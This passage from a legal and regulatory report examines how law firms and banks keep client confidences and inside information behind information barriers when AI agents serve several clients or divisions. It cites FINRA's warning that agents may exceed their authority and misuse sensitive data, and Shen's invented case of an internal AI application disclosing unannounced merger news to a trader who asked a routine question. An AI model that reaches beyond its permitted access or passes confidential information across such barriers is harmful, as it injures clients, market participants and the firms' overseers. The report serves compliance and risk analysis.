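Of the US texts, only Alabama's recommends documenting each human checkpoint. California requires appropriate monitoring, which is difficult without logs, but doesn't specify what the logs should contain. Opinion 512 has no specific rule on logging.

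After a leak, a firm may have to show that it made reasonable efforts to prevent it, so it should keep good records. These should include a dated copy of the provider's terms, a record of the agent's permissions on each matter, and a note of what the lawyer told each client before obtaining consent. The firm should also record who approved each outgoing message and the results of its access control tests.

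These records can also hurt the firm. A log showing 400 approvals in an hour would be good evidence that nobody was reading what they approved, and a failed test that led to no change would be worse than no test. That is a reason to act on the results rather than stop keeping records, since a disciplinary body is unlikely to believe that a firm with no records was careful.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Client consent | What the agent may do | Human review | Logging |
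|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Advisory | Needed before client information enters a self-learning tool | No specific rule on agents | Depends on the tool and task | No specific rule |
| California | Advisory | Needed if the tool may pose material risks | No unsupervised legal advice or decisions; no filing or contact with a court on its own | Lawyer approves outputs, advice and filings; a person reviews client information before the agent sends it out | Appropriate monitoring; no set contents |
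| Alabama | Formal opinion applying existing duties | Existing rules apply | May take steps on a matter after a human checkpoint | Before the agent acts on a client matter | Firm documents the checkpoint |
| New York | Advisory | Guideline 4A covers communication, disclosure and consent | Guideline 9E covers systems authorised to act | Aim is to keep legal decisions in human hands | No separate guideline |
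| Florida draft | Proposed; no vote yet | Recommends telling clients when they deal with an AI program or an agent records them | No depositions, negotiation of claims or work needing a lawyer's own judgment | Lawyer must do the reserved work | No rule reported |

A firm with offices in several states may have to follow more than one state's rules. Under Model Rule 8.5, a lawyer handling a court case must generally follow the rules of the place where the court sits. For other work, the lawyer must usually follow the rules of the place where they act or where their conduct has its main effect. An agent shared by all the offices won't reliably identify which rules apply to each email. The simplest policy is to apply California's limits on outgoing information everywhere and, if Florida adopts its draft, to switch off the reserved tasks for Florida matters.

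### England and Wales, and the European Union

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales. Its binding codes of conduct were not written for AI, but they apply to work done with an AI agent. Paragraph 6.3 of both codes requires solicitors and firms to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. A firm also remains accountable when it works through others, including contractors.

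The SRA showed in 2025 how it might apply these duties when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The regulator first sought assurance about confidentiality, conflicts of interest and the checking of work. Garfield's system needs the client's approval before it takes a step, and named solicitors remain accountable for what it does. California would have a lawyer give that approval. A client can judge whether to press a customer for £2,000, but is less likely than a lawyer to notice that a letter discloses privileged information.

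The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) represents the national bars. Its non-binding guide on generative AI aims to raise lawyers' awareness and treats confidentiality, information to the client and conflicts of interest as separate questions. The CCBE's older code of conduct, which covers lawyers' cross-border work where national bars have adopted it, is more definite on providers, stating that a lawyer must require anyone engaged in providing the professional service to observe the same confidentiality as the lawyer.

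National law can be stricter. In Germany, a lawyer who reveals a client's secret without authority may be committing a crime. Section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act lets lawyers give service providers the access they need, but only under a contract that binds the provider to secrecy and warns it of the criminal penalties. The client must consent if the service directly serves a single matter. A German firm could therefore need consent for an agent it hires only for A's bid, but not for one it licenses for general office use. This is almost the reverse of Opinion 512, under which the shared system causes more concern.

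### Does confidentiality depend on what a firm can afford?

Because the reasonable-efforts standard takes account of cost, it seems to let a poor firm protect its clients less than a rich one. A large firm can buy a separate workspace for each client and employ people to read the logs, while a solo lawyer may have one account and no IT staff. A solo lawyer's client in a divorce or asylum case could suffer at least as much from a leak as A would, and has no easy way to find out how little the lawyer spent on security.

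The Alabama State Bar says the same obligations bind solo lawyers, small firms and large firms, even though their resources and risks differ. Cost is only one factor in choosing protections, and highly sensitive documents can justify a large expense. A client can require stronger protection than the rule does, though in practice a tenant facing eviction usually can't insist on it the way a bank can.

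A better reply is that a firm does not have to connect an agent to a client's file. The cost factor makes most sense for things a lawyer can't avoid, such as storing papers or communicating with clients. If a firm can't afford to run an agent safely on an asylum case, it can leave the agent out at no cost, so the expense of separation is a reason not to use the agent rather than a good reason to use it without separation.

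This reply is weaker when a lawyer can afford to do the work only with an agent. A legal aid lawyer who gives up the agent may have to turn clients away, and some of them might reasonably prefer a small risk of disclosure to having no lawyer. Informed consent is useful here because the client can weigh the risk against a real benefit. But the client should not have to accept risks that are very easy to remove, such as an agent that can open every file in the office when it needs only one.

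English law is stricter. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, said the duty to a former client is to keep information confidential, not merely to take reasonable steps to do so. The SRA's paragraph 6.3 also doesn't mention reasonable efforts. An English firm that leaks A's ceiling therefore can't defend itself just by showing how much it spent on security, although its precautions would affect how seriously the regulator treated the breach.

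The stricter rule gives clients a better claim after a leak, but it doesn't help a small firm pay to prevent one, and A would still have lost the auction. Cost also matters less under the American rule than the objection suggests, because Rule 1.6(a) makes no allowance for it. Once a lawyer on B's team recognises the $42 as A's figure and passes it on, it makes no difference how expensive a better system would have been.

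## Keeping a law firm's opposing clients apart

Lawyers owe their clients loyalty as well as confidentiality, and an information barrier protects only confidentiality. A firm may therefore have to turn away a client's opponent even if the barrier would keep the client's secrets perfectly.

### Conflicts, imputation and screens

Under ABA Model Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict of interest if acting for one current client means acting directly against another, or if duties to one create a significant risk of limiting the work for the other. For example, a lawyer advising client B who knows the most that opposing client A would pay must either use that information against A or fail B by ignoring it. The lawyer may still act for both if they reasonably believe they can serve each competently and diligently, no other law forbids it, and each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.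 Even with consent, a lawyer can't represent clients who are suing each other in the same case.

Rule 1.8 forbids a lawyer from using a client's information to that client's disadvantage without informed consent. Rule 1.9 requires a lawyer to get a former client's written consent before representing an opposing party in the same or a substantially related matter.

Rule 1.10 extends these conflicts to colleagues, which lawyers call imputation. If A's lawyer cannot act for B, nobody else in the firm can either, including a partner in another city who has never seen A's file. Screening sometimes prevents imputation. Oregon's rules, quoted in the Oregon State Bar's *Advance Waiver of Prospective Client Conflicts* (2026), define screening as isolating a lawyer "from any participation in a matter" through timely and reasonably adequate procedures.

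| Who has the conflict under the Model Rules | Does it spread to the firm? | Is a screen enough without the client's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer for a current client (1.7) | Yes | No |
| A lawyer who acted for a former client at the same firm (1.9) | Yes | No |
| A lawyer who brought the conflict from an earlier firm (1.9) | Yes | Yes, with written notice and other conditions; some states don't allow it |
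| A lawyer who heard harmful information from a prospective client (1.18) | Yes | Yes, with written notice, if the lawyer tried to limit what they heard |
| A nonlawyer, such as a secretary (comment to 1.10) | No | Yes, and the firm ordinarily must set one up |

Because A, B and C are current clients, the firm needs their consent to act for all of them, and they gave it on the condition that the firm use separate teams. If the agent breaks that condition, the firm may lose their consent and have a conflict that no screen can resolve.

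In England and Wales, the SRA lets solicitors act for clients competing for the same objective if the clients consent in writing and the firm has effective safeguards. This exception does not cover public takeovers, so an English firm could not normally act for all three bidders unless the target were a private company.

### When an intake agent hears too much

A firm can also acquire a conflict of interest from someone it never represents. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, allows lawyers to use agents to question prospective clients, with conditions. In its example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of signing up a client. The agent creates one sub-agent to gather facts, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the answers in the firm's client system.

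If the agent sends that letter without asking a lawyer, the recipient may believe that the firm represents them. In Oregon, whether a lawyer-client relationship exists depends on the client's reasonable belief, so the firm could gain a current client, and a Rule 1.7 conflict, without any lawyer agreeing to the representation. The opinion recommends disclaimers, an automatic alert to a responsible lawyer who can review the chat promptly, and a lawyer's approval before the agent takes autonomous action.

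Suppose a fourth bidder, E, opens the chat on the firm's website. The agent asks what E hopes to achieve, and E replies that it will pay up to $45 a share but that its financing expires in March. Even if E then hires another firm, Rule 1.18 still protects it. E's answer would almost certainly count as "disqualifying information", meaning information that could significantly harm E in the matter, so the whole firm may have to stop acting for A, B and C. The Oregon State Bar lists factors that courts may consider when deciding whether information is disqualifying, such as whether it is public and whether it reveals strategies or weaknesses.

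The firm could ask E and the affected clients for written consent, but E has little reason to give it. Without that consent, the firm must show that the lawyer who received the information took reasonable measures to avoid hearing more than they needed to decide whether to take E on. It must also screen that lawyer in time and promptly notify E in writing. If an agent asks open questions about E's plans, the firm would probably fail to show that it took reasonable measures. The agent should ask only for the parties' names and the general subject, check for conflicts, and leave the rest to a lawyer.

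It is unclear whom the firm should screen if no lawyer has read the chat. Opinion 2026-208 refers to lawyers receiving information through a chatbot, so the firm would struggle to argue that nobody received it. The safest course is to deny access to the transcript to everyone working for the other bidders, and to any agent they use. Under the opinion, lawyers should also promptly enter people who give information this way in the firm's conflict system. That entry should leave out the $45, since colleagues across the firm may search the system.

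A firm can make a consultation conditional on the person agreeing that nothing they disclose will disqualify the firm. Oregon accepts such waivers in principle, but ticking a box before an online chat is weak evidence of *informed* consent.

### The Bolkiah test

The leading English case on former clients is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998 and the law reports date to 1999. Between 1996 and 1998, 168 people at the accountancy firm KPMG worked for Prince Jefri, the Sultan of Brunei's youngest brother. Much of the work supported a large lawsuit, and KPMG learned what he owned and through which companies. About two months after that work ended, KPMG agreed to help the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had chaired, trace money that had left its funds. KPMG did not tell the prince or ask for his consent.

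KPMG set up a barrier. It chose staff who said they had no confidential information about the prince, gave them a restricted room in another building and separate file servers, and deleted the electronic records of his case. Its solicitors held the paper files. Eleven of the roughly 50 people on the new job had worked for the prince before, though KPMG maintained that none of them knew anything confidential. The solicitors contacted 146 people who had worked for him, and all of them confirmed that they had kept his affairs within the team. The solicitors could not trace another 23 who had worked for him.

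The Lords still stopped the investigation, although they let KPMG continue as the agency's auditor. They applied the same test as for solicitors because KPMG had done work similar to a solicitor's. As *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* sets out, a former client must first show that the firm holds his confidential information and that it is or may be relevant to a new matter in which the other client's interests are or may be adverse to his. The firm must then prove that there is no real risk of the information reaching the people acting for the other client. A "fanciful or theoretical" risk does not count, but a real one need not be substantial. The Lords refused to weigh a small risk against the interests of the firm and its new client, as KPMG had wanted.

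CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) describes the firm's burden as heavy. KPMG had set up its barrier ad hoc, within one department whose staff moved between projects. Lord Millett, who gave the main opinion, thought an effective barrier had to be an established part of the firm's structure.

Three months later, the England and Wales High Court read that remark less strictly in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). The accountants Robson Rhodes were helping investors to sue another firm, PKF, when the two firms announced plans to merge. The judge considered the crucial question to be "will the barriers work?", regardless of when the firm had built them. He also refused to make the investors describe how a leak might happen, because nobody can predict mistakes.

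He allowed the merger but required the three accountants who knew the investors' secrets to work in different premises from the PKF staff involved and have no professional contact with them. Robson Rhodes also had to delete the files from its computers and backups, leave one copy with its solicitors, and let an independent auditor check its systems.

The Bolkiah burden mainly helps former clients. According to Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall*, it did not apply when a small firm acted against a company that had opposed the firm's client in an earlier case. Even a barrier that works may not be enough. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on conflicts of interest for litigation experts* (2021) describes a dispute in which everyone accepted that barriers prevented disclosure between two parts of a consultancy group. The court still upheld an order against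 the group because the group's contract with the first client required it to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Is the agent behind the barrier?

A law firm may keep the lawyers for opposing clients A and B apart but let both teams use an AI agent that has read both clients' files. No court appears to have decided whether the information barrier still holds in that case.

The firm would compare the agent to its document system, which also holds both clients' papers but isn't screened. The rules define screening as the isolation of a *lawyer*, and the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Oregon's Opinion 2026-208 also fits this view because, as NWSidebar points out, it applies the duty to supervise nonlawyers to the company providing the service and does not treat the agent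 as an assistant.

A would reply that a document system doesn't recommend prices, whereas the agent chooses what to read, writes notes and advises both sides, much as an employee would. A secretary who had typed A's bid ordinarily couldn't work on B's, however discreet she was. KPMG's staff could at least swear that they had kept quiet, and a court could question them, but an agent's assurance that it has forgotten A's ceiling is very weak evidence.

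Agency law helps the firm somewhat even if the AI agent resembles an employee. An agent in the legal sense must normally pass relevant information to the person they act for. But estate agents and stockbrokers often serve competing clients, and Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* quotes English authority that their contracts contain an implied term allowing this and requiring them to keep each client's information confidential. This depends on the clients knowing that the agent also acts for their competitors. Someone selling a house expects the estate agent to have other houses for sale, but A may not know that B's lawyers use the same software. Lawyers also owe stricter duties than estate agents.

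The comparison with an employee goes too far if it covers every use of the same model. If A's and B's lawyers worked at different firms and both used Claude, nobody would think the firms shared an employee. Because the model itself has no memory, a single firm should be able to maintain the barrier by giving each client a separate copy of the agent, with its own index, notes and logins. Nothing the agent learned from A's file is then available for B's work.

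An information barrier should fail if one continuing agent works for both client A and client B from a common set of notes. Calling the agent a tool wouldn't change this, since a barrier would also fail if a document system showed A's bid to B's team. It should fail too if the clients' work shares a session, because one client's aims can influence the advice given to the other. A model that the firm has trained on its clients' files is a harder case because the training may have stored A's figures in the model itself, and separate logins can't remove them.

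The New York State Bar Association covers conflicts of interest in Guideline 7A and agents in Guideline 9E, so a firm whose teams share an agent has to read the two together. The commentary on conflicts, in section 8.7, is about a page long, compared with about twelve pages on supervision. A New York court would start from the state's binding rules. Under Rule 1.7, a conflict exists if a reasonable lawyer would conclude that the work involves representing "differing interests". Rule 1.10 requires firms to check new work against their current and past clients. This check would show that A and B are rivals, but not that their teams share an agent.

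### If A asks a court to remove the firm

In the original example, B's memo quotes A's $42 ceiling, so the firm would almost certainly lose. Suppose instead that the memo recommends a bid of $43 without quoting anything from A. A learns that B has outbid it by a dollar and that the same agent worked for both. A then dismisses the firm and asks a court to stop the firm from acting for B.

Under the Bolkiah test, A could easily show that the firm knows A's ceiling and that the figure matters to B. The firm would then have to prove that the figure could not reach B's team. Its best evidence would be access settings that were in place before A's first bid paper, and complete search logs showing that no query from B's matter returned anything of A's. The firm would also need to account for every note the agent could read while working for B, every login the agent could use, and every administrator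 who could open both files. A gap in the logs would hurt the firm, because A doesn't have to prove that a leak occurred.

Logs showing that the agent had none of A's material would also be the best way to resolve the suspicion about the $43 price, because the price must then have come from somewhere else. If the logs are incomplete, repeat runs without A's material would help, but they wouldn't prove how the agent reached its original answer.

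The court would also want to know whether the barrier will keep working after the next software update, so the firm should offer continuing tests as well as its past records. A can't inspect all the evidence itself, because the logs contain B's and C's secrets. An independent auditor, like the one in *Young*, could check the logs and report only whether any information crossed the barrier.

In the United States, A would usually raise the issue in a lawsuit, perhaps one that B brings over the bid, by asking the court to disqualify the firm. Courts are wary of such motions because parties use them to deprive opponents of their lawyers. But A was a current client when the agent did the work, and many courts don't let a firm escape the stricter rule for current clients by ending the relationship. Evidence that the software worked might not be enough. The firm would have to prove that A's consent,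 which required separate teams, covered what the firm did. A would argue that an agent working for both sides belonged to both teams. A firm can avoid this argument by describing the agent in the consent letter and using a separate copy of the agent for each bidder from the start.

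## Keeping inside information behind the barrier in a financial firm

A bidder such as A can consent to its law firm acting for a rival, but its consent would not usually allow its bank's traders to trade on news of the bid, because the rules on inside information protect other investors as well as the client. If the traders bought the target's shares knowing that a bid was coming, the shareholders who sold to them would miss the rise in price.

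### Two sides of a bank

A large bank may advise on a takeover while its traders deal in the target's shares. Bankers call the deal teams the private side, and the traders, salespeople and research analysts the public side. The information barrier between the two sides lets both businesses run at once. Without it, the traders would have to stop dealing in a company's shares whenever their colleagues took on a confidential deal, and other investors would notice that they had stopped.

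Sacks and Blau (2023), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, list the minimum elements of a barrier as written policies, wall-crossing procedures, a restricted list and a watch list. Wall-crossing is the formal process for bringing someone over the barrier. Suppose A's advisers want a trader's opinion on how the market would react to a bid. They ask the compliance department, which checks that the deal team needs this trader, records the time and explains that the trader can't deal in the target's shares or advise anyone on them until the deal becomes public or collapses.

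The watch list is a secret list of companies about which the bank has, or may soon have, inside information. Compliance staff use it to look for suspicious trades while traders carry on as normal. The restricted list is open to staff and limits trading in the companies on it. Adding a company to that list can suggest a deal, so banks often wait until the deal is public. An agent that can read the watch list could give away the bank's confidential deals without opening any deal files.

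EU and UK law also require companies and their advisers to keep insider lists, which name each person with access to inside information and record why they have access and when they got it. An AI agent is not a person, so it doesn't go on the list, but anyone who can use the agent to retrieve the information arguably has access. If 4,000 employees share an agent that searches the deal files without restriction, an accurate list might need 4,000 names.

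### The rules and their texts

Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act, as published by GovInfo, requires every registered broker or dealer to "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures reasonably designed" to prevent the firm or its staff from misusing material non-public information. The procedures must suit the firm's business. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act, reproduced in Justia's *Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information* (2020), puts the same duty on investment advisers, who include many fund managers.

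A firm can break these sections even if nobody trades on the information. Mondaq draws this lesson from a case that the SEC, the US securities regulator, brought against MCH, a broker-dealer and equity research firm. MCH had a written rule that it must put a company on its restricted list before publishing research on that company, but it failed to enforce the rule from 2006 to 2012. The SEC treated that failure as a violation of section 15(g) without having to prove insider trading.

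When a firm uses an AI agent, maintaining and enforcing the procedures is likely to be harder than writing them. A bank's policy may forbid traders to open deal folders, but if the IT department later connects an agent to those folders, a trader can get their contents from the agent without breaking the policy.

If someone trades on the inside information, the SEC can also seek a penalty from the firm under the provision reproduced by CustomsMobile. The penalty applies if the firm knowingly or recklessly failed to maintain the required procedures, and that failure substantially contributed to the insider trading or permitted it. The maximum is three times the trader's profit or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. If a test showed that traders could retrieve deal papers and the firm did nothing for months, that would be good evidence of recklessness.

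The EU and UK Market Abuse Regulations are nearly the same on these points. Both define inside information as precise, non-public information about an issuer or its securities that would be likely to affect their price significantly if it became public. They forbid anyone to deal on it or to disclose it except in the normal exercise of their work, and this disclosure rule is broader than the US ban on misuse. In *Grøngaard and Bang* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that an earlier version of the exception covered only disclosure that was strictly necessary for the work.

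Article 9 of both regulations protects a bank whose traders deal in a company's shares while its advisers hold inside information about the company. To qualify, the bank must have had effective arrangements ensuring that the information did not reach the natural person who decided on the trade, or any other natural person who may have influenced the decision. It must also not have encouraged or influenced the trader.

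The first condition fits agents badly. Suppose an agent has read A's bid papers, and when a trader asks it for ideas, it recommends the target's shares and cites only public accounts in support. The bank seems to meet the first condition, because no human who knew about the bid influenced the trade. It would probably fail the second, because its own system made the recommendation. No court appears to have decided the point. In the United States, Rule 10b5-1 gives firms a comparable defence if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable procedures. It is unclear who that individual would be if an agent placed the trade on its own.

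The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, covers Chinese walls in SYSC 10.2 of its handbook. A firm that maintains a wall may withhold information held in one part of its business from people in another part, and from the customers they serve. A broker can then advise a customer to sell the target's shares the day before the bid without being at fault for not mentioning the bid. The FCA's definition of maintaining a wall includes taking reasonable steps to keep it effective and to monitor it adequately. A bank that never checked what its agent could retrieve for traders would struggle to rely on this rule.

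UK firms can also face penalties for weak systems even when nobody has proved market abuse. In 2022, the FCA fined Citigroup Global Markets about £12.6 million for shortcomings in how it monitored trading for abuse.

### Virtu's shared passwords

The closest precedent for an agent's shared account is the SEC's case against Virtu Americas, a US broker-dealer that executed orders for large institutional customers and also traded for its own profit. In a complaint filed in September 2023, the SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates could open an ordinary database of completed customer trades, including the traders who dealt for the firm. They could allegedly log in with two sets of generic usernames and passwords that staff widely knew and shared.

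The database held the customer's name, the security, the price, the volume and whether the customer was buying or selling. A trader who saw that a pension fund had been buying one company's shares all day could guess that it would buy more the next day, and buy them first. The SEC described this kind of misuse as a significant risk. According to Investment Executive's *Court settlement*, the SEC also alleged that Virtu had not tracked who opened the data and so could not determine whether its traders had used it.

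Virtu said the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database, and that it had voluntarily told the SEC about the problem in 2019, according to a Reuters report carried by KELO-FM. Similar problems can arise when a firm connects a new tool to old files.

Virtu Americas settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). On 2 December 2025, a New York federal court entered a judgment that permanently forbids the firm to violate section 15(g) and orders it to pay $2.5 million. The SEC dropped all its other claims, including those against the parent company. It had accused both companies of misleading customers about their barriers, partly by promising "systemic separation between business groups".

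Virtu is therefore a useful warning, but it is limited as a precedent because the case settled before a court decided whether the firm's procedures were reasonably designed. At the August 2024 hearing where the judge refused to dismiss the case, both sides agreed that there was no earlier decision on point for section 15(g), according to the National Law Review.

An agent can recreate the problem even if every employee has a personal password. Suppose bankers and traders sign in to the agent under their own names, but the agent searches the bank's databases through a single account of its own. The databases then can't distinguish a banker's request from a trader's. Unless the agent applies each user's own permissions, its account works like a password that everyone shares.

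The agent has one advantage over Virtu's database in that the bank can record every question and answer and later check what a trader saw. But Virtu's traders would have had to look for inside information, whereas an agent may give it to a trader who asked for something else.

### A merger in the answer to a routine question

Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, gives an invented example. A sales trader, who handles customers' orders on the public side of an investment bank, asks an internal AI application to summarise "all of our major activities in the past 30 days" on a listed stock. The application replies that customers traded an average of $34.56 million of the stock a day. It adds that the bank's merger team has reached a milestone, with another named company due to sign an agreement next Wednesday to acquire the stock's issuer.

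The question was reasonable. The trader presumably meant the trading desk by "our", but the application searched the whole bank. Shen traces the fault to the data sources that the engineers connected, and gives the rule they broke: an application should reach only what its user is authorised to see. The policy forbidding traders to read deal files may have been sound, but the access control failed before the model generated any text.

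A second control might have caught the answer before it reached the trader. Shen suggests "control agents" that check a reply before it goes to a client, and a bank could use the same method internally. But if the agent answers freely about every stock except this one, the trader will learn from its refusal that something is going on. The reply should therefore contain only the trading volume, with no sign that the software removed a sentence.

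The merger news is almost certainly inside information. It identifies the buyer, the target and the date, and a takeover usually moves the target's share price. Whether the trading volume is inside information is less clear. An average across all customers reveals much less than Virtu's named orders, but in a thinly traded stock, one customer might account for most of the volume.

The trader now holds inside information, although nobody wall-crossed them and they never asked for it. So does any colleague who reads the chat. The agent may also have saved the news in its notes and could pass it to the next trader who asks about the stock. Support staff who open the logs would become insiders as well.

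The bank then has to do several things the same day:

1. The trader stops dealing in both companies' securities, tells compliance privately and does not forward the answer. Their own accounts are covered too, including any on prediction markets.
2. Compliance treats the trader as wall-crossed from the moment the answer appeared, not from the moment they reported it. In the EU or the UK, the bank adds them to the insider list with that time and takes reasonable steps to get their written acknowledgment of the duties that follow. US law has no general insider-list requirement, but the firm's own procedures will normally call for a record, and section 15(g) requires the firm to enforce them.
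3. Someone who doesn't know about the deal takes over the trader's customers in the stock. Compliance should give colleagues a neutral reason for the change. Putting the stock on the restricted list at this point could spread the news further.
4. The IT team cuts the agent's route to the deal files and preserves the logs and notes. Nobody should test the fault by repeating the question from another trader's account, since that could create another insider.
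5. Compliance searches for similar answers to other staff and reviews trades made since the first one. In the EU and the UK, the bank must report a reasonable suspicion of insider dealing to the regulator without delay.
6. The deal team tells its client. Under the EU and UK regulations, a listed company that has delayed an announcement must publish as soon as it can no longer ensure confidentiality. One trader who reported the answer at once and owes the bank a duty of confidence probably doesn't force an announcement. A trader who had already pasted the answer into a message to customers might.

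It is better for compliance to impose the restriction at once, while it checks with the deal team, and to give the trader no opinion on whether the news is true. Compliance could plausibly say that the agent made the merger up, since models do invent things, but if the merger is real, that would be a lie that invites the trader to trade. Asking the trader to sign an acknowledgment would more or less confirm the merger.

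A trader who learns about a planned merger can't forget it, so if the signing slips from Wednesday to the spring, the desk can't let them trade that stock for months.

### Would a separate agent for each division help?

Shen recommends different versions of an internal application for divisions that already have a barrier between them, such as public and private markets. This is a good idea for a bank's main barrier because the traders' agent would have no deal papers to retrieve, even in response to a badly worded question. Separate versions are also easier to check than thousands of individual permissions.

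But Shen's proposal depends on restricting the data that each version of the agent can access. If both versions search the same database through the same account, there is no barrier between them, even if they have separate names and screens.

The division is also too large a unit for some purposes. Suppose one team at the bank advises A while another lends to B for a rival bid. Both teams sit on the private side, so an agent they share could pass A's $42 ceiling to B's lenders. Shen's other main control, which limits the application to files the individual user may open, suits this case better. But if someone has saved a deal memo in a folder open to the whole bank, an agent searching on a trader's behalf could find it in seconds, even though the trader would probably never have come across it.

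A trader who crosses the barrier for A's deal (a "wall-crossing") needs A's papers for a week or two but still works on the public side for every other stock. Moving the trader to the private-side agent would expose all the other deals to them. The bank could instead give the trader a temporary agent that holds only A's papers, then withdraw it, though the trader would remain restricted until the deal became public. Compliance staff must see both sides of the barrier, so nobody else should be able to use their agent.

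Even a well-separated public-side agent might infer that a deal exists without any confidential deal file crossing the barrier. If it can read the staff directory, calendars and room bookings, it may find that six merger bankers have met the target's finance director three times this month. A bank should therefore check what an agent could infer by combining the ordinary records on the public side.

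It makes sense to use both of Shen's controls, with separate agents on either side of the main barrier and permissions within each agent for each user and deal. Shen also recommends recording each application's intended users and data sources, and getting new approval before a material change such as adding a new group of users. Otherwise, a bank could undo the separation by giving a successful deal-team tool to the trading floor.

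### What regulators have said about agents

FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers under the SEC, has given the most detailed advice. Its 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, was the first in the series to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA (2025) warned that agents may exceed their authority, disclose or misuse sensitive data, and take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It asked firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where a human should intervene and how to track what the agent does.

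FINRA stated that the report creates no new requirements, but the existing rules it refers to bind FINRA's members. FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. If a firm's supervisors review traders' emails but never review what the agent tells those traders, its supervisory system has a gap.

It is less clear which of an agent's records a firm must keep. SEC rules require broker-dealers to keep communications relating to their business, generally for at least three years. An agent's email to a customer about an order is clearly covered, but a trader's question to the agent, or a note the agent wrote to itself, might not be. FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of the model was in use, but doesn't say the rules always require this. A firm that wants to prove its barrier worked should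 keep the prompts and outputs regardless, behind the same barrier as the deal files they may quote.

FINRA describes giving "human and non-human accounts" the least access they need as an effective practice. This is the report's most relevant recommendation for Virtu's problem, though it appears outside the section on AI. An agent's account is non-human, and a single login that opens both customer trades and deal files would be very far from that practice.

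In January 2026, Ruppert described the kinds of agent that member firms were beginning to explore, including conversational agents that draw on several systems, surveillance agents that look for insider trading, and agents that devise and execute trades. A surveillance agent may need access to the watch list, which a trading agent must never have. Ruppert also warned that agents lack tacit knowledge. A banker in a lift with a trader knows not to mention a deal without having to check the policy, but the bank has to build that restraint into an agent's permissions.

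FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That is about 800 firms, based on the SEC's figure of roughly 3,184 brokerage firms under FINRA, cited in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). The number using agents may be much smaller, since firms can use generative AI without using agents.

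The new report is more specific than the previous one. It suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. Taken strictly, the last suggestion would exclude the trading agents that Ruppert described eleven months earlier. This restriction would prevent an agent from trading on a leaked merger by itself, but Shen's trader could still read the news and place the order by hand.

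FINRA is also worried about staff using inside information to trade event contracts, whose payout depends on the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some firms limit employees to contracts on nonfinancial subjects or make them disclose their accounts. If a bank checks only share trades after a leak about a merger, it could miss a bet on whether the merger will happen.

The SEC has said less about agents. Its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, announced on 23 October, include "super intelligence and other advanced technologies" (SEC, 2026). Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for what most people call artificial intelligence. Hunter also cites the law firm MoFo's observation that the emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their AI to how they defend themselves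 against attacks that use it. The priorities also cover the protection of customer information under Regulation S-P.

The priorities describe what examiners are likely to look at, but they create no duties. They are not exhaustive, so an examiner can ask how an agent fits a firm's section 15(g) procedures and can refer weak answers to the enforcement division. The SEC plans to use AI in its own examinations, and the law firm Proskauer, quoted by Hunter, thinks examiners with these tools "may simply find more". SEC staff do not consent to AI notetakers in examination meetings, so firms should keep their agents out of those meetings.

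The UK's FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones. Senior managers can be personally accountable for the parts of a firm they run, so a bank should be able to name the person responsible for what its agent can retrieve. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, instead proposed guidelines in November 2025 on managing AI risk for all financial institutions, expressly including risks from AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much harm each use could do, and apply controls in proportion. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS may take it into account when it assesses a firm.

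| Text | Where | Status | Consequence for a firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act section 15(g); Advisers Act section 204A | US | Binding | Written procedures must be reasonably designed for the agent's access, and the firm must enforce them |
| Market Abuse Regulations | EU, UK | Binding | Inside information may reach staff only in the normal exercise of their work; insider lists must stay accurate |
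| FCA rule on Chinese walls | UK | Binding condition for firms that rely on a wall | The firm must take reasonable steps to check that the wall still works |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US | Binding on member firms | The supervisory system must cover the agent's work |
| FINRA's 2026 and 2027 reports; Ruppert's observations | US | Observations and suggestions | Narrow access, logs, human oversight and a way to shut the agent down |
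| SEC examination priorities for 2027 | US | Guide to likely examinations | Examiners may ask about AI, mainly in connection with security |
| FCA's approach to AI | UK | Policy statement | Existing rules apply |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Singapore | Proposed in November 2025 | Inventory, risk assessment and proportionate controls |

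## Applying data protection law to an agent that works across clients

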